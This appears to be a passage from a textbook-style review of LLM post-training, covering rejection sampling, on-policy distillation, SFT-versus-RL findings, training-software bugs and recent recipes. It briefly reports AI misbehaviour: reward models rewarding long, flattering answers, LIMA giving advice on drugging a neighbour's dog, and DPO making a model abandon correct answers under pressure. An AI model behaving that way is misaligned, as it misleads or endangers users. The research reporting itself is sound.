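The base models they tested solved between 3% and 30% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72%. A 151-kilobyte program, about the size of a photograph, raised it to 78%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The first gains take far fewer bits than the later ones, which is how LIMA could do so well with 1,000 examples while Raghavendra and colleagues kept finding improvements with more.

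Later training made high scores much easier to reach. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, levelled off at 58% accuracy on the maths problems, and reaching that level took a program of about 6 gigabytes. The finished version reached 83%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte raised its accuracy little. The higher score shows that later training did more than expose what the base model could already do. The comparison somewhat favours the finished model, because its later training included data for this test. The program lengths are only upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

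### Preferences inside the demonstrations

LIMA had no preference stage, but more than half of its demonstrations were selected partly by reader votes. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the top-voted answer to each question and required a score of at least 10. They chose the stories from Reddit's most upvoted posts. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for votes, length and style raised a smaller model's average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

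Rejection sampling does the same thing systematically:

1. A model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, or a program checks whether they are correct.
3. The developer keeps the best answer, or the correct ones, and discards the rest.
4. Ordinary SFT trains a model to copy the answers that remain.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, the SFT model gives answer C, the highest-scoring one, 10% of the time. The best of $n$ samples is therefore C unless none of them is C, which happens with probability $0.9^n$.

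| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Best of 4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 1.28 |
| Best of 16 | under 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.56 |

A model that perfectly copied the best-of-16 answers would score higher than the RLHF model in the last row, even though it was trained only with SFT. It would also inherit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if answer C scored well only because it was long and flattering, the demonstrations would teach the model to write that way.

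Rejection sampling with a checker instead of a reward model can find demonstrations for problems that a model rarely solves. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* allowed up to 128 attempts per maths problem and kept one correct answer. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Dropping the hardest problems, which the model never solved during reinforcement learning, removed about a third of the data, but SFT still did about as well in maths and did better on other kinds of reasoning.

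Rejection sampling lacks some of the advantages of reinforcement learning. It discards answers that might have shown the model what to avoid, and its samples go out of date as the model changes unless the developer draws new ones.

Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on preferences from the model that wrote the demonstrations. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text as they copied more of ChatGPT's answers, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so the imitation models picked up some of RLHF's effects without a reward model or preference comparisons. In a study that compares "SFT" with "RLHF", both models may therefore have learned from preferences, as with the AlpacaFarm models that Kirk and colleagues tested.

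### On-policy distillation

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. In its simplest form it is just SFT, with a stronger model (the teacher) writing the demonstrations for the model in training (the student). In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

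1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. At each position in that answer, both models calculate their probabilities for the next token, given everything the student has written so far.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training reduces the loss, and the updated student writes new answers.

If $p_t(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's, the loss on one answer is

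$$L = \sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

This is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, summed over the tokens in the answer. A more common version, which takes less compute, uses only the token the student wrote at each position.

Suppose the student has written "The train leaves at" and gives "nine" and "ten" probabilities of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 99% and 1%. If the student writes "ten", the log ratio for that token is $\log(0.5/0.01) = 3.91$, and training makes "ten" less likely. If it writes "nine", the log ratio is $\log(0.5/0.99) = -0.68$, and training makes "nine" more likely. RLHF would give the whole answer one score, so it would take many scored answers to identify the time as the problem.

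Like DAgger, the method reduces exposure bias, and unlike SFT, it can lower the probability of a bad token that the student tends to write. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares it with ordinary distillation, keeping the loss the same and changing only which model writes the text.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a teacher's corrections can become unreliable after the student makes an error. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that training on a stored set of the student's answers often worked better than sampling new ones throughout, and that the initial overlap between student and teacher helps predict which method will work. But Chen and colleagues found that answers generated once before training weren't enough to prevent forgetting, so the best choice may depend on whether a developer wants to add a new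 skill or protect old ones.

### Skipping SFT

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, using automatic checks of its answers. It became very good at maths and programming without any demonstrations. But its answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the main model, R1, DeepSeek began with SFT on a small set of reasoning examples. *Olmo 3* also includes a version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

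R1-Zero shows that SFT isn't strictly necessary when a program can check the answers and the base model sometimes gets them right. Base models differ a lot in how often they do. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included a great deal of maths, while Llama-3.1-8B's used more general text. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that Llama started reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60% after SFT on 46,000 worked solutions. With methods that combined the two kinds of training from the start, its reward began near zero and rose slowly.

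Skipping SFT would hurt an open-ended chat assistant more than it hurt R1-Zero. R1-Zero's checker tested whether the final answer was correct, not whether the response was readable, and readability is much of what people want in chat.

### Too much SFT

At large companies, separate teams may run the two stages, each with its own targets. Developers often assume that the SFT model with the best scores will also be the best after reinforcement learning. To test this, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, mostly on maths, using more than a million GPU hours (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025).

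For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Training for eight epochs on the same data instead of two gave better scores after SFT but clearly worse scores after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores quickly because those examples were closest to what the model would already write, but the resulting models gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on examples of mixed lengths. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT improved the score before reinforcement learning and lowered the score after it.

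Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples did better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

A model can score higher after SFT yet be able to solve fewer problems. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest averages 50%, while one that solves each problem 30% of the time averages only 30%. Given 64 attempts at each problem, however, the first still solves half and the second solves practically all of them. Reinforcement learning can make the second model's occasional successes routine, but the first model produces no correct answers to the remaining problems for it to reinforce.

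Kang and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts predicted the final result better than the SFT score did. Validation loss was also a better predictor, even though it is a poor measure of how good an SFT model's answers are.

Two later studies support the same conclusion. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that overtrained models moved further from the base model and became overconfident in their next-token predictions. Reinforcement learning then changed and improved them less than it did moderately trained models. *PriFT* (2026) found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which concentrates on tokens the model already assigns a fairly high probability, produced a better SFT model than the ordinary loss but gained less from reinforcement learning. PriFT's method, which uses the base model's probabilities to guide SFT, gave the best results after both stages,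 by 3.7 points on one small maths model and 5.0 on a larger one.

### Two software bugs

By 2025, several studies had reported that SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed worse than reinforcement learning alone, or than mixing the two throughout training. Limozin and colleagues traced part of this gap to errors in widely used training software.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the updates. From September 2024, if a developer also moved part of the calculation to the computer's main processor to save memory, DeepSpeed used only the update from the first piece. With eight pieces per batch, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect, but nobody noticed because training didn't crash.

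The second bug was that several programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those results, instead of averaging over all tokens. If one piece has 100 answer tokens and another has 1,000, each token in the first counts ten times as much as each token in the second.

Fixing the first bug raised an SFT model's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with working software. LUFFY adds stored expert solutions to reinforcement learning, and SRFT combines the SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch.

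| Training | Six maths tests | Three tests of science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

On a set of maths tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the two-stage model scored 43.7 and the best mixed method 21.5. SFT alone scored 33.9.

The correction restores the standard order for maths, but SRFT still did best on the other tests. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and got lower scores than the original publications reported. They used published figures for the other three.

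Some disagreements have causes other than the bugs. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists LUFFY and SRFT among the studies that favoured skipping or merging stages. It finds that the two-stage order does better than hybrids if SFT preserves the model's ability to explore. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that whether SFT helped depended on its amount and kind.

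The bugs may also have affected the wider debate about SFT and generalisation. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* trained its SFT models with LLaMA-Factory, which still had the averaging bug when Limozin and colleagues wrote. If the bug affected those runs, the study's finding that SFT tied with reinforcement learning may understate what SFT can do.

### Three recent recipes

Olmo 3 Instruct is trained in the usual order: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the first two stages, lists about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT data include about 302,000 examples from real chat conversations, 228,000 of tool use and 137,000 of following precise instructions. The preference data have no separate set for tool use, but they include 10,000 pairs for longer conversations, a category the SFT data lack. SFT thus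 teaches the basic skills and formats, and DPO produces most of the later gain in chat win rate.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each area, such as maths, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist gets SFT on data from its area, then reinforcement learning with a reward suited to that area. A single final model then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. It receives what the specialists learned from the reward models as token-by-token corrections to its own answers.

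*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, ends with RLHF in something close to its original form. The model answers prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, and a reward model scores the answers. The developers ignored the dataset's own answers and human labels and used an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so they collected no new human comparisons. They also subtracted points for length. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the feedback would apply to the model's current answers.

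In all three recipes, SFT makes the model usable and a later stage does much to improve its answers. Refusals seem to start in SFT. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the harm was implicit, and gave dosing advice to someone who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog. In Olmo 3, DPO changed the safety score by about three points at most, so most of the model's caution must have been there before DPO. Preference training can still change which requests a model refuses, and Rufus-Air's last stage could do so through its HH-RLHF prompts.

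Honesty is harder to assign to one stage. SFT can teach a model when to decline, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment. DPO made Olmo 3 Instruct 7B better at recalling facts but quicker to give up correct answers under pressure. A general reward model like the one in Rufus-Air can penalise a false statement only if it detects that the statement is false.
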